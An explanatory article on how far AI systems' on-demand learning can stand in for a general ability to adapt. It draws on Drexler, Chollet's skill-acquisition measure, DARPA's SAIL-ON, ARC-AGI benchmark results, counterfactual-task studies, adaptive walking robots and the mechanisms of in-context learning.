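# How far learning on demand can replace a general ability to adapt in AI systems

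## What is being compared, and what counts as adaptation

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can handle an unfamiliar task in two ways. In on-demand learning, it acquires the missing skill when the task calls for it, from a manual, examples, practice or further training. With general adaptive capacity, it adapts the skills it already has to the new task at the first encounter, without retraining, practice runs or outside help. People routinely mix the two and seldom notice which one they are using. The difference is easier to see in AI systems because developers train a system before releasing it, and the released system may change very little from one task to the next.

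Suppose a small firm uses an office agent, a program that uses a language model to read the screen, click and type. For a year the agent has entered invoices in a popular accounting package. Then the firm buys a competitor that keeps its books in a program a local developer wrote in the 1990s. The agent's training contained nothing about this program. The menus have odd names, and every entry stays in a provisional ledger until somebody closes the day. The agent now has forty invoices to enter in this program.

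One agent might manage straight away, without instruction. It recognises ordinary double-entry bookkeeping under the odd names, enters an invoice, and notices that the ledger total has not changed. It looks for the reason, finds the command that closes the day, and enters all forty invoices. Another agent gets stuck at the first screen. Somebody then finds it the manual, or a bookkeeper enters three invoices as a demonstration, or the agent practises on a copy of the books, or the developer trains the underlying model overnight on recordings of people using the program. By Tuesday afternoon, this agent has also entered the forty invoices.

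The difference can't be seen in the ledger alone, but it becomes clear when nobody can find the manual, or when the first wrong entry sends a payment that the firm cannot take back. It is also a difference of degree, since the agent already knows bookkeeping and only the program is new to it. A task is novel to the extent that neither the system's training nor its designers prepared for the solution.

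### Training and use

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer feeds the network a piece of text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The developer then normally freezes the weights and releases the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training the model further, for instance on recordings of the accounting program.

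In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed while the context window changes. The context window is the text or other input that the model can take into account at one time. For the office agent, it holds the instructions, the latest screens and a record of the steps so far. Pasting a manual into the context window can greatly improve the agent's work without changing the weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The window empties when the session ends, so the next session starts with the same weights and nothing from the manual, unless another part of the system has saved a note to a file.

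In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) uses this split between training and use to distinguish two meanings of "intelligence". People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even though the child can do little, but they call an expert intelligent for what she can do and hardly care whether she is still learning. The two usually go together in humans, so one word serves for both. Drexler separates them with a thought experiment. If a drug or a neurological defect stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, but she went on producing brilliant solutions, people would still call her intelligent. He points out that this separation is routine in AI, because each released version of a system can be "a fixed, stable software object". Another of his examples is reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a system's behaviour during training and the trained system then performs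 without receiving any.

Separating learning from use has consequences with no close human counterpart. Many copies of a system can pool their experience, and the developer can use it to make an update that every copy downloads. The system that does the work also doesn't have to learn, since learning can happen elsewhere (in the limit, in a service that develops new services). Drexler cared about this mainly because a system that does not change in use is easier to predict, and therefore to control.

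His argument establishes that competence can exist without lasting learning, but not quite that competence at a *novel* task can exist without taking in anything new. The expert in the thought experiment still holds the problem in mind for an hour, tries an idea, and drops it because of a result she saw ten minutes ago. The drug removes only what would have remained the next morning. An office agent with fixed weights is in much the same position. It may work out the day-closing command on Monday and have to work it out again on Tuesday. The distinction between learning and competence is therefore different from the distinction between on-demand learning and general adaptive capacity, though the two are easy to confuse.

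Writers on AI safety distinguish two ways an AI system can become competent at an unfamiliar task. In the task-based route, developers optimise the system for each task separately, as they did with systems that play Go or StarCraft. Electricity is similar in that the technology is general, but engineers still had to design every appliance. In the generalisation-based route, developers train the system on something broad and rely on what it learns to carry over to tasks that were not in its training. A standard example is GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It was trained to predict the next word, and it then set records on a number of other language tests without any training aimed at them.

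These are ends of a spectrum. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, trained by playing against itself, and its developers then tested it against opponents with quite different styles. One can call this a single task, or two tasks with a small step of generalisation between them, and no fact about the system determines which description is correct. Any claim that a task was novel is ambiguous in the same way.

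People disagree, though, about how far the task-based route can go. Drexler expected that services for particular tasks, together with services for developing more of them, could eventually cover practically everything. Sceptics accept this for areas where data is plentiful, such as driving, but not for jobs like running a company, where a good decision depends on the industry, the firm's culture, its competitors and the next few decades of politics. They argue that nobody can simulate all that well enough to train a system on it, and that there are too few chief executives to learn from directly. If the sceptics are right, a system gets good at such work mostly by reusing abilities it acquired on other tasks, much as people do.

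Learning on demand also depends on a general ability to adapt. An agent that learns a 1990s accounting program from its manual has to make sense of an unfamiliar manual, and an agent that generalises poorly may need too many demonstrations for the learning to be worthwhile. Any learning quick enough to be useful therefore probably requires some of the ability it is meant to replace, though how much is an open question.

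### Skill, and what it cost to acquire

If an observer cannot tell from performance on a task how a system acquired the skill, a measure of adaptation has to take the system's history into account. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the best-known proposal of this kind. It argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. The resulting score reflects the developers' effort and is weak evidence of the system's ability to generalise. Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the test differs from the practice material.

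In words, each task contributes the skill reached, multiplied by the difficulty of generalising, divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. In symbols, lightly simplified:

$$I=\underset{T\in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}\Pr(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator puts on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training on the task, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system to the required skill level, so a learner that reaches that level half the time loses about half its score.

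The other three quantities rest on algorithmic complexity. Write $H(s)$ for the length of the shortest computer program that produces $s$, and $H(s|r)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it has $r$ to work from. Let $Sol$ be the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Then:

- Priors, $P$, are the share of $Sol$ that the system's starting state already accounts for: $P=\left(H(Sol)-H(Sol|IS_0)\right)/H(Sol)$, where $IS_0$ is the system before training.
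- Generalisation difficulty, $GD$, is the share of $Sol$ still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice material: $GD=H(Sol|TrainSol,IS_0)/H(Sol)$. (Chollet's accompanying text calls this the share that those things *explain*. The formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and the rest of his argument needs that reading.)
- Experience, $E$, adds up, step by step, the relevant information in the training data that was still new to the system, and divides the total by $H(Sol)$.

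Suppose the shortest adequate program for the accounting job is 1,000 bits long. The office agent as released lacks 600 of those bits, so $P=0.4$. If it has also fully mastered the practice invoices, it still lacks 300, so $GD=0.3$. Of two agents with these values, one absorbs everything at first sight and accumulates 300 bits of experience, so $E=0.3$ and its score is $0.3/(0.4+0.3)$, or about 0.43. The other needs the same information twice, so $E=0.6$ and its score is 0.30. An agent whose developer built in complete knowledge of the program enters every invoice perfectly, but its starting state leaves nothing to work out, so $GD$ and its score on this task both fall to about zero. Chollet intended this result, because he treats skill as a property of the finished program and intelligence as a property of the process that produced it.

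No general procedure can compute $H$, so the formula can guide thinking and test design but can't give a value for a real system. Chollet mentioned computable approximations and did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, expresses doubt that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. A more important limit for comparing learning with adapting is that the formula counts only information. An agent that needs just two examples would score very well, even if it got one of them by sending a payment to the wrong supplier. Chollet lists time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added, but leaves that work to others.

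Chollet also defined novel tasks more precisely. *System-centric* generalisation is the ability to handle what the system itself has not met before. *Developer-aware* generalisation is the ability to handle what neither the system nor its developer has met. If the office agent's developer had anticipated old accounting programs and written special rules for them, the agent could pass a system-centric test because of the developer's foresight. General adaptive capacity requires developer-aware generalisation. He also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Entering a new invoice in the familiar package is local generalisation. Handling an unforeseen accounting program is broad generalisation, which covers surprises across a category of related tasks. Extreme generalisation covers tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

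### Noticing that something has changed

Chollet's set-up gives the agent a task, but an agent in an office has to realise that there is one. If it enters forty invoices, sees forty confirmation messages and never looks at the ledger total, it will see no reason to learn anything, however efficiently it can learn.

The American defence research agency DARPA (2019) announced a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to develop systems that act appropriately in situations nobody had laid out in advance. Its manager, Ted Senator, gave the example of a chess game whose rules change halfway through: the board grows, rooks start to move like bishops, or the goal becomes capturing all the opponent's pawns. According to the full announcement, in ASDNews' *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), Senator wanted such a system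 to recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt its response, and then update its model of the world.

*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) reports that the programme accordingly had some groups build generators of novelty and others build the agents that had to detect, characterise and accommodate it. This split makes it possible to hide the novelties from the agents' developers. The novelties included changes to objects, other agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. In these terms, the old accounting program brings new objects (unfamiliar fields and menus) and a new rule about closing the day. The rule is more troublesome because the menus are visible on the screen, while the only sign of the rule is a total that doesn't change.

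Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, drew on the SAIL-ON plans to define the problem by its inputs and outputs. An agent starts with expertise that works well in some range of environments. It then gets limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes impair its performance. It has to work out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would restore it. His example is an underwater vehicle that leaves familiar coastal water and meets strange currents and kelp that fouls its propellers. Such an agent needs separate parts to perform its tasks, compare observations with expectations, diagnose which piece of its expertise is at fault, and repair that piece without changing the others. Relearning everything would take too long, and reinforcement learning is impractical without a simulator because it needs millions of repeated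 runs.

Langley assumes that changes in the environment last, so he calls for long-term learning rather than short-term adaptation. In Senator's scheme, adaptation is the third stage and the updated model is the fourth. Both therefore recognise a stage at which the agent copes with a change and a later one at which it has learned something lasting from it. General adaptive capacity, as such, covers only the coping stage.

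*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), a more recent independent monograph, adds the condition that adjusting to one task must not destroy a system's competence on earlier ones. It describes a stage between narrow and general AI in which a system makes a substantial share of its own configuration decisions, based on what it finds out about the task. The system must also be able to revise those decisions when the task changes, without a human retraining or redeploying it. Kriuk calls the requirement to keep earlier competence "preservation under revision" and lists it with three other distinguishing criteria: self-configuration in response to the task, detection of changed conditions, and a minimum of settings that a human still has to choose.

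Kriuk's book contains no experiments, and his preferred yardstick, the number of settings a human must choose, tracks the developer's workload more closely than how the office agent performs on Monday morning. The preservation criterion is still worth keeping, because networks that train on new material tend to lose earlier skills (catastrophic forgetting). Much work on continual learning, which means learning a succession of things while keeping and building on the earlier ones, aims to prevent this. A developer who retrains the agent overnight on the old program should check on Tuesday that it can still use the popular one. Methods that don't change the weights meet the criterion with almost no extra effort, at least once the session is over, but they also tend to produce no lasting learning.

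### Four questions for any mechanism

None of these definitions is wrong, and choosing among them would settle little, but they suggest four things to find out about any mechanism of adaptation or learning. The first is *what changes*: the weights, the contents of the context window, a stored file, or the whole system when someone builds a new one. Drexler's separation is based on this. The second is *who supplies the information*, which is behind Chollet's worry about developers and Kriuk's insistence that the system make its own decisions. The third is *how many attempts* the system needs, which is the subject of both Chollet's experience term and Langley's reference to limited experience. The fourth is *what remains afterwards* of both the new skill and the old ones.

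Applied to the office agent, the answers look roughly like this.

| How the agent copes | What changes | Who supplies the information | Attempts needed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out from the screen | Context window | The accounting program itself | No practice runs | Nothing, unless the agent keeps notes |
| Reads the manual | Context window | Whoever found the manual | None or a few | Nothing, unless the agent keeps notes |
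| Practises on a copy of the books | Context window, perhaps a file | The agent, from the results of its own entries | Several, possibly many | The file, if there is one |
| Developer fine-tunes the model | Weights | The people whose sessions the developer recorded | Many training examples, few or none in use | New weights, possibly with weaker old skills |

Only the top row describes general adaptive capacity. The other rows describe forms of on-demand learning, which differ from each other at least as much as they differ from general adaptive capacity.

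In-context learning shows why the separate answers are more useful than a single label. Suppose the bookkeeper puts three finished invoices into the agent's context window, and the agent enters a fourth correctly. If learning means a change in the released software, as Drexler's argument suggests, the agent has shown competence without learning. His expert without long-term memory could do the same. In Langley's vocabulary, the agent's behavior is short-term adaptation, because the change does not last.

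Chollet's formalism allows two answers. It distinguishes an "intelligent system", which turns experience into a program for the task, from the resulting "skill program", which is frozen but may have a working memory. If the language model is the skill program and its context window is the working memory, the three invoices are just input to that program. If we instead treat the model and its context window together as the intelligent system, the invoices are experience that goes into the denominator, and the agent has acquired a skill.

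Kriuk lists in-context learning among the ways a system can reconfigure itself. For large pretrained models, however, he counts it only to the extent that the model does the adjusting, rather than a person who engineers the prompt. The bookkeeper chose the three invoices, so it is doubtful that the case meets this stricter test. Under the definitions of general adaptive capacity and on-demand learning, the case is on-demand learning, because demonstrations are outside help.

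If the agent instead opens the ledger on its own initiative, finds three old invoices, and infers from them how to enter the fourth, this counts as general adaptive capacity because nobody has helped. The weights are the same as before, the context window may hold exactly the same three invoices, and even the calculation inside the model may be the same. Much of the dispute over whether such models "really" learn in use is therefore about terminology. The factual questions are who found the three invoices, whether three were enough, and whether the agent will need them again tomorrow.

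### Gain from experience

The gain from experience is a system's score on a task after earlier related tasks minus its score on the same task without them. Langley describes a similar comparison for experiments on transfer, in which researchers plot one learning curve for a learner with prior training and another for a learner without it.

Suppose the test consists of 20 bank reconciliations in the old accounting program. A fresh copy of the office agent gets 8 right (40%). Another copy first spends a morning entering invoices in the same program, keeps its notes, and then gets 13 right (65%). The gain from experience is 25 percentage points. A rival agent gets 17 right fresh (85%) and 18 after the same morning (90%), a gain of 5 points. The rival is clearly the better agent for immediate use. Its small gain may mean that it learns little from experience, or only that it had little room to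 improve, since no score can exceed 100%. A gain can also be negative, when habits learned from the invoices interfere with the reconciliations.

Twenty jobs are too few to establish much. If the jobs are independent, the difference between 40% and 65% has a standard error of about 15 points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 25 points. With 200 jobs on each side, the standard error falls to about 5 points. Langley recommends averaging over tens of runs for the same reason, and he would also measure separately how long the agent takes to detect a change and how fast it improves afterward.

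The gain does not measure how much experience the agent needed. An agent that improves by 25 points after one morning of invoices has the same gain as one that takes three years, but much higher sample efficiency, meaning that it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. The gain also leaves out losses on other tasks. If the agent's score on the popular accounting package drops from 90% to 82% over the same period, an evaluator who tests only the new program will miss that 8-point loss.

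## Reusing existing skills at the first encounter

If the office agent enters the forty invoices in the old accounting program without help, it combines skills it already has, such as bookkeeping and navigating menus, in a way that is new to it. This recombination is the mechanism closest to a general ability to adapt. Much of the research on it uses small coloured puzzles because the knowledge needed to solve them can be listed briefly.

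### Solving a puzzle nobody has practised

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019 alongside his formula for skill-acquisition efficiency. Researchers now call the original set ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In the format described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), each puzzle shows typically two to five pairs of grids, with at most 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. The same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to draw the correct output for a new input. The rules draw on things that small children grasp, such as counting, symmetry, and the fact that objects persist. No puzzle needs language or factual knowledge, and each has its own rule.

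Suppose every input grid shows several coloured shapes on a black background, and every output grid shows only one of them. A solver might go through these steps:

1. It represents the puzzle. A language model receives the grid as rows of digits, so it has to find the shapes among the digits and decide which properties to record (colour, size, position, holes).
2. It proposes a rule made of operations it already knows, say "find the shapes, measure them, keep the largest".
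3. It checks the rule against the demonstration pairs. The rule reproduces the first and third outputs, but in the second pair the largest shape is a red block and the output shows a small blue ring.
4. It revises the rule. The ring has a hole, and so do the shapes that survived in the other two pairs. "Keep the shape with a hole" reproduces all three outputs, so the solver applies it to the new input.

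Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call this kind of cycle a refinement loop and treat it as the main theme of that year's progress. Jeremy Berman's system writes candidate rules in English, while E. Pang's writes them as Python programs and collects useful fragments in a library as it goes. Both generate many candidates, test them on the demonstration pairs, and repeat until a candidate reproduces every pair. A reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does something similar within one long text. The length of that text varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

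In ARC, the puzzle's demonstration pairs serve as the check. A person made those pairs, which complicates the claim that the solver has no outside help. By the same standard, the three invoices that the bookkeeper entered for the office agent counted as help. But the agent had a task before it saw the invoices, whereas the pairs are the only statement of the puzzle's task. It is reasonable to call puzzle-solving adaptation at the first encounter, though it is close to in-context learning.

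The check is also incomplete. In the invented puzzle, if the shape with a hole is also the only one that never touches the edge of the grid, two different rules fit all the evidence. The second attempt partly protects the solver against this. The office agent has no pairs, so its check is the ledger total. This works only if the agent knows whether and how the total should change, and checks it. Chollet and colleagues conclude from the 2025 results that existing methods can reliably automate a task if the model's training covered the relevant knowledge and the task gives feedback that a system can verify.

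Repeated revision can help a lot when answers can be checked. Chollet and colleagues verified that a revision loop built by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original set, from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. The model itself didn't change, so the gain came from how the loop used it. However, people had designed the loop for this kind of puzzle, and their work should be counted as part of what the gain required.

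### Search without much insight

A computer can also recombine skills by trying every combination. If a program has a library of 100 grid operations, there are 10,000 ways to apply two of them in sequence, and a computer can test them all against the demonstration pairs in moments. There are 10 billion sequences of five, and testing them all starts to become impractical.

Many of the original puzzles had solutions short enough to find by brute-force search. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found that all the entries from that year together solved 49%, mostly with variations of brute-force search. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC solvers, also finds that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two reasoning steps. A high score could therefore reflect a fast computer and a sensible library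 more than skill at choosing what to try.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules interact. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed rectangle, rescale the coloured objects, and put each into the hole that matches its shape. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to work through all the others before placing the last. The designers also removed puzzles if they judged that one program could solve both members of a pair. They wanted to test whether a system can combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways, which the office agent also has to do.

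### How people and models scored

Two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers paid 407 members of the public to try candidate puzzles, with a $5 bonus for each correct solution. They succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, counting any test grid viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt. On the puzzles that made the final selection, the success rate was 66% counted by test grid and 75% counted by puzzle. Occupation, programming experience and mathematical background had no clear relationship with performance.

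The common claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two testers solved each puzzle, out of between two and ten who tried it. The designers had discarded candidate puzzles that failed this condition. A model that scores above 75% is ahead of the average tester, though not of the testers as a group. Chollet and colleagues report that testers took an average of 2.7 minutes per completed task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next benchmark in the series, gives a longer estimate of about five minutes for ARC-AGI-2, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

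Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles was still around 34%. The score jumped when systems began to do more work on each puzzle at the time of use, either by reasoning and searching or, in the best competition entries, by changing their weights. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. This extra work raised scores much more than making the models larger had, which is fairly direct evidence that the puzzles require something beyond retrieving stored skills, at least for models of that time.

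ARC-AGI-2 then went through the same cycle much faster. The May 2025 scores below come from the benchmark's paper. The December 2025 scores come from the analysis of that year's competition by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, and from the verification of Poetiq's loop. The 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's results table, which lists one score per release.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
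|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | – | 54% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Scores started at effectively zero, since the designers treat anything below 5% as noise. Differences between the top scores mean little. The leaderboard set has 120 puzzles, so the step from 95.0% to 95.8% is a single puzzle, and the standard error at that level is about two points. The amount of reasoning also matters less than it did. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model scores 88.3% at its high reasoning setting and 90.4% at its maximum.

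### How much of the rise is general ability

The leaderboard puzzles are not public, so a model normally can't have memorised the answers. There is still some risk, because companies' servers receive the puzzles during testing. But a developer can prepare a model for that kind of puzzle by training it on the public ones, generating a million more in the same style, and rewarding the model for solving them. The leaderboard score would then go up, even though the model's intelligence as measured by Chollet's formula might go down.

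There is evidence that models have had some preparation for ARC. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, their instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, and the grids contained only digits. The model still referred to green and magenta in its reasoning and matched them to the digits 3 and 6, as ARC does. They infer that ARC material was well represented in its training data. They believe this helps models solve the puzzles, but say they cannot measure how much it helps or tell whether any company included it on purpose.

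Small specialised systems show roughly what puzzle practice alone can do. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Cognizant reports that it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Combining eight such models raised the figures to about 80% and 22%. NVARC, the winning entry in the 2025 competition, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and reached 24% on a fully private ARC-AGI-2 set, at $0.20 per puzzle.

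These results make an ARC-AGI-1 score nearly useless as evidence of general ability, since a network trained only on coloured grids can solve three quarters of the puzzles. They weaken ARC-AGI-2 less, because specialised systems that practised on puzzles solved only about a quarter of the set (24%), while the leading general models solve nearly all of it (95%). That 71-point gap can't all be credited to general ability, because the specialised systems were small or ran on a tight budget. A company that trained a huge model on a large supply of practice puzzles might score much higher than the results from either approach alone suggest.

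Scores on other formats give some indication of how far the skill carries over. In ARC Prize's table, GPT-5.6 has 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, whose interactive games require a player to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The gap doesn't discredit the ARC-AGI-2 score, because exploring is an additional skill, but it shows how little one could infer from that score about a task in a different form. GPT-6 did far better on the games two months later, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" without claiming that the model is AGI. By then the format of the games had been public for months, so the same doubt about preparation applies.

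Both explanations are probably right, but nobody outside the companies can work out how much each contributes. A company could learn a lot by training two copies of a model, one with ARC-like material and one without, and comparing their scores. Without such an experiment, a score of 95% on ARC-AGI-2 is good evidence that a model can combine familiar operations into a new rule, in a format it may know very well, but much weaker evidence that it would find the command that closes the day.

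### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another way to tell adaptation from habit is to change one rule of a task that a system does well. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), is the best-known early example. They gave language models eleven tasks, each in a standard version and a "counterfactual" version with a changed assumption. In the arithmetic task, the models had to add in base nine instead of base ten, so that 35 plus 46 makes 82 rather than 81. In a chess task, knights and bishops swapped starting squares. The researchers also used separate questions to check whether the models had understood the changed assumption.

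GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base ten but did much worse in base nine, and results on the other tasks followed the same general pattern. The models usually still did better than chance, so they were doing more than recalling memorized answers. People also slow down and make mistakes in base nine, although most could get the right answers with time and paper. The drop is best taken as a measure of how much performance depended on the usual conditions. These models came before the training methods that produced reasoning models, so their scores don't show how current systems would perform.

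*MATH-Perturb*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), applied the idea to early reasoning models. It made small edits to 279 hard competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. The score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. Some of the errors came from applying a familiar method without checking whether it still fitted the problem, a failure at the third of the steps described earlier. Much stronger models have since replaced both of these, so the size of the drop is out of date.

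A more recent case comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, whose results The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, which looks more like recognition than discovery. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on that genre of puzzle, but his test can't reveal what data Anthropic used. This is also only one comparison on one private benchmark, and results from single games are weak evidence.

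Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, takes a similar view of the newest results. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that Astra is probably a real advance, and says the key question is how robustly it can model unfamiliar situations. He expects it to do best where answers can be verified and to have trouble with open-ended work.

The accounting program is an altered task of this kind, because the agent's old routine for entering invoices is almost right. A nearly familiar program may be more dangerous than a completely unfamiliar one, because the agent can finish its old routine and get the wrong result without anything prompting it to check. An unfamiliar program would at least give the agent a reason to stop and think.

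### Choosing from a stored repertoire

Some systems adapt by picking a suitable behaviour from a large stock their developers prepared, without composing anything new. Two studies of walking robots show how much adaptation this allows and how much of the work must be done before deployment.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that adapts its gait after being damaged. Before the robot walked, a computer simulated an intact copy of it and searched for fast gaits that differed in how much each leg touched the ground. This produced a map of roughly 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each. The researchers then damaged the real robot in five ways, including by removing a leg. Without diagnosing the damage, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its actual speed, and adjusted the predictions for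 similar gaits. If a gait that relied on the missing leg failed, for example, the predictions for similar gaits would fall and the robot would try a different part of the map. It stopped once a gait it had tested was at least 90% as fast as the highest speed predicted for any other. It usually found a workable gait within two minutes, after a few trials.

The robot can check a gait only by walking and measuring its speed. Strictly speaking, this is on-demand learning, since the robot needs practice runs after the damage. It needs few of them only because the researchers had already run an enormous search in simulation. They had prepared for walking, though not for any particular injury, and the method can't produce a gait that is missing from the map.

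*Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate trials. Its method, ROAM (Robust Autonomous Modulation), starts with several pre-trained behaviours. Each has a value function, which estimates how well that behaviour will do from the robot's current state. These estimates tend to be unreliable in unfamiliar states, so an extra training step before deployment raises a behaviour's value in states covered by its training and lowers it elsewhere. During use, the robot keeps comparing these values and switches to the behaviour that seems to suit its current state. It can also keep adjusting the chosen behaviour. In tests, a Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, moved forward even with roller skates on its feet.

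All of this happens within a single episode, without resets or human correction. ROAM's selection of behaviours is closer to general adaptive capacity than the six-legged robot's, though any further adjustment of the chosen behaviour is learning on the job. ROAM still has to act on a choice to find out whether it was good. A walking robot can stumble, switch behaviours and carry on, but an agent that selects the wrong payment routine finds out only after the money has been sent.

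## Learning from examples and documents in the context window

The office agent is less likely to send a wrong payment if it has the bookkeeper's three finished invoices, or the program's manual, in its context window before it starts.

In-context learning came to wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Like GPT-2, GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word. But when a user wrote a few worked examples of a task in the prompt and left the last one unfinished, GPT-3 often completed it in the same way. Li, Ding and Hu credit Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper on GPT-3 with highlighting this effect in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026). Researchers have since proposed several competing explanations for it.

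### Recognising a task or inferring a rule

Suppose a prompt gives three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, and the model translates it. The model could already translate, so the examples only showed which of its skills the user wanted.

Now suppose the old accounting program needs a code on each invoice. The three finished invoices have LE03 for a Leeds supplier in March, YO05 for York in May, and HU11 for Hull in November. For a Bath supplier in June, the agent enters BA06. A local developer invented this rule, so the agent can't have recognised it from training and must have inferred it. The two cases look alike from the outside, since in both the agent receives a few examples and gives a correct answer. The difference between them is also a matter of degree, because the agent already knew about initials and month numbers.

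It is hard to tell whether a large language model is recognizing a rule from its training or inferring one from the context, because nobody has a list of the rules in its training text. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) avoided this problem by generating their own data. They trained a tiny transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the present one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. They drew a limited set of tables, each with ten states, trained the network to predict the next state, and then tested it on chains from outside the set.

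As a smaller, invented example, suppose the network was trained on only two chains. In one, B follows A 90% of the time and C follows it otherwise. In the other, these proportions are reversed. In a new sequence, B follows the first A. A network that recognises chains can already put the odds at nine to one in favour of the first chain, so it gives B an 82% probability of following the next A. A network that only counts what has followed A so far has just one observation to use.

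But if the sequence comes from a third chain, in which B follows A 60% of the time, counting works better. After a hundred occurrences of A, the counting network predicts B at close to 60%, while the recognising network assigns nearly all its probability to the first chain and predicts B at 90%. Recognition needs less evidence, but it fails on rules outside the set it can recognise, as the six-legged robot did when the gait it needed was missing from its map.

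### How varied the training has to be

Gibson and colleagues found that the number of different chains in training determined which method the network finally learned. Early in training, it used only how common each state was in the sequence. With few chains, it then memorised them and did badly on any others. Above a threshold number of chains, it abruptly switched to counting what had followed the current state, which also worked on chains that were not in its training data. The training time needed for this switch did not depend on how far the number of chains exceeded the threshold.

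There was also a higher threshold. When the number of chains was between the two thresholds, the network counted for a while, then drifted back to memorising as training continued, because memorising predicted the training sequences slightly better. This took longer the closer the number of chains was to the upper threshold. Gibson and colleagues estimate that the delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to that threshold, so halving the distance makes the general phase last about four times as long. They hypothesise that above the upper threshold the network keeps counting indefinitely because it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many separate chains.

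The researchers also tested which internal connections mattered by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the counting network, the first layer attaches to each state a record of the state before it. The second layer then searches the sequence for earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. Earlier work had described this circuit, which is called an induction head. The memorising network instead pools the whole sequence into a summary of which chain probably produced it, and that summary adjusts the later layers.

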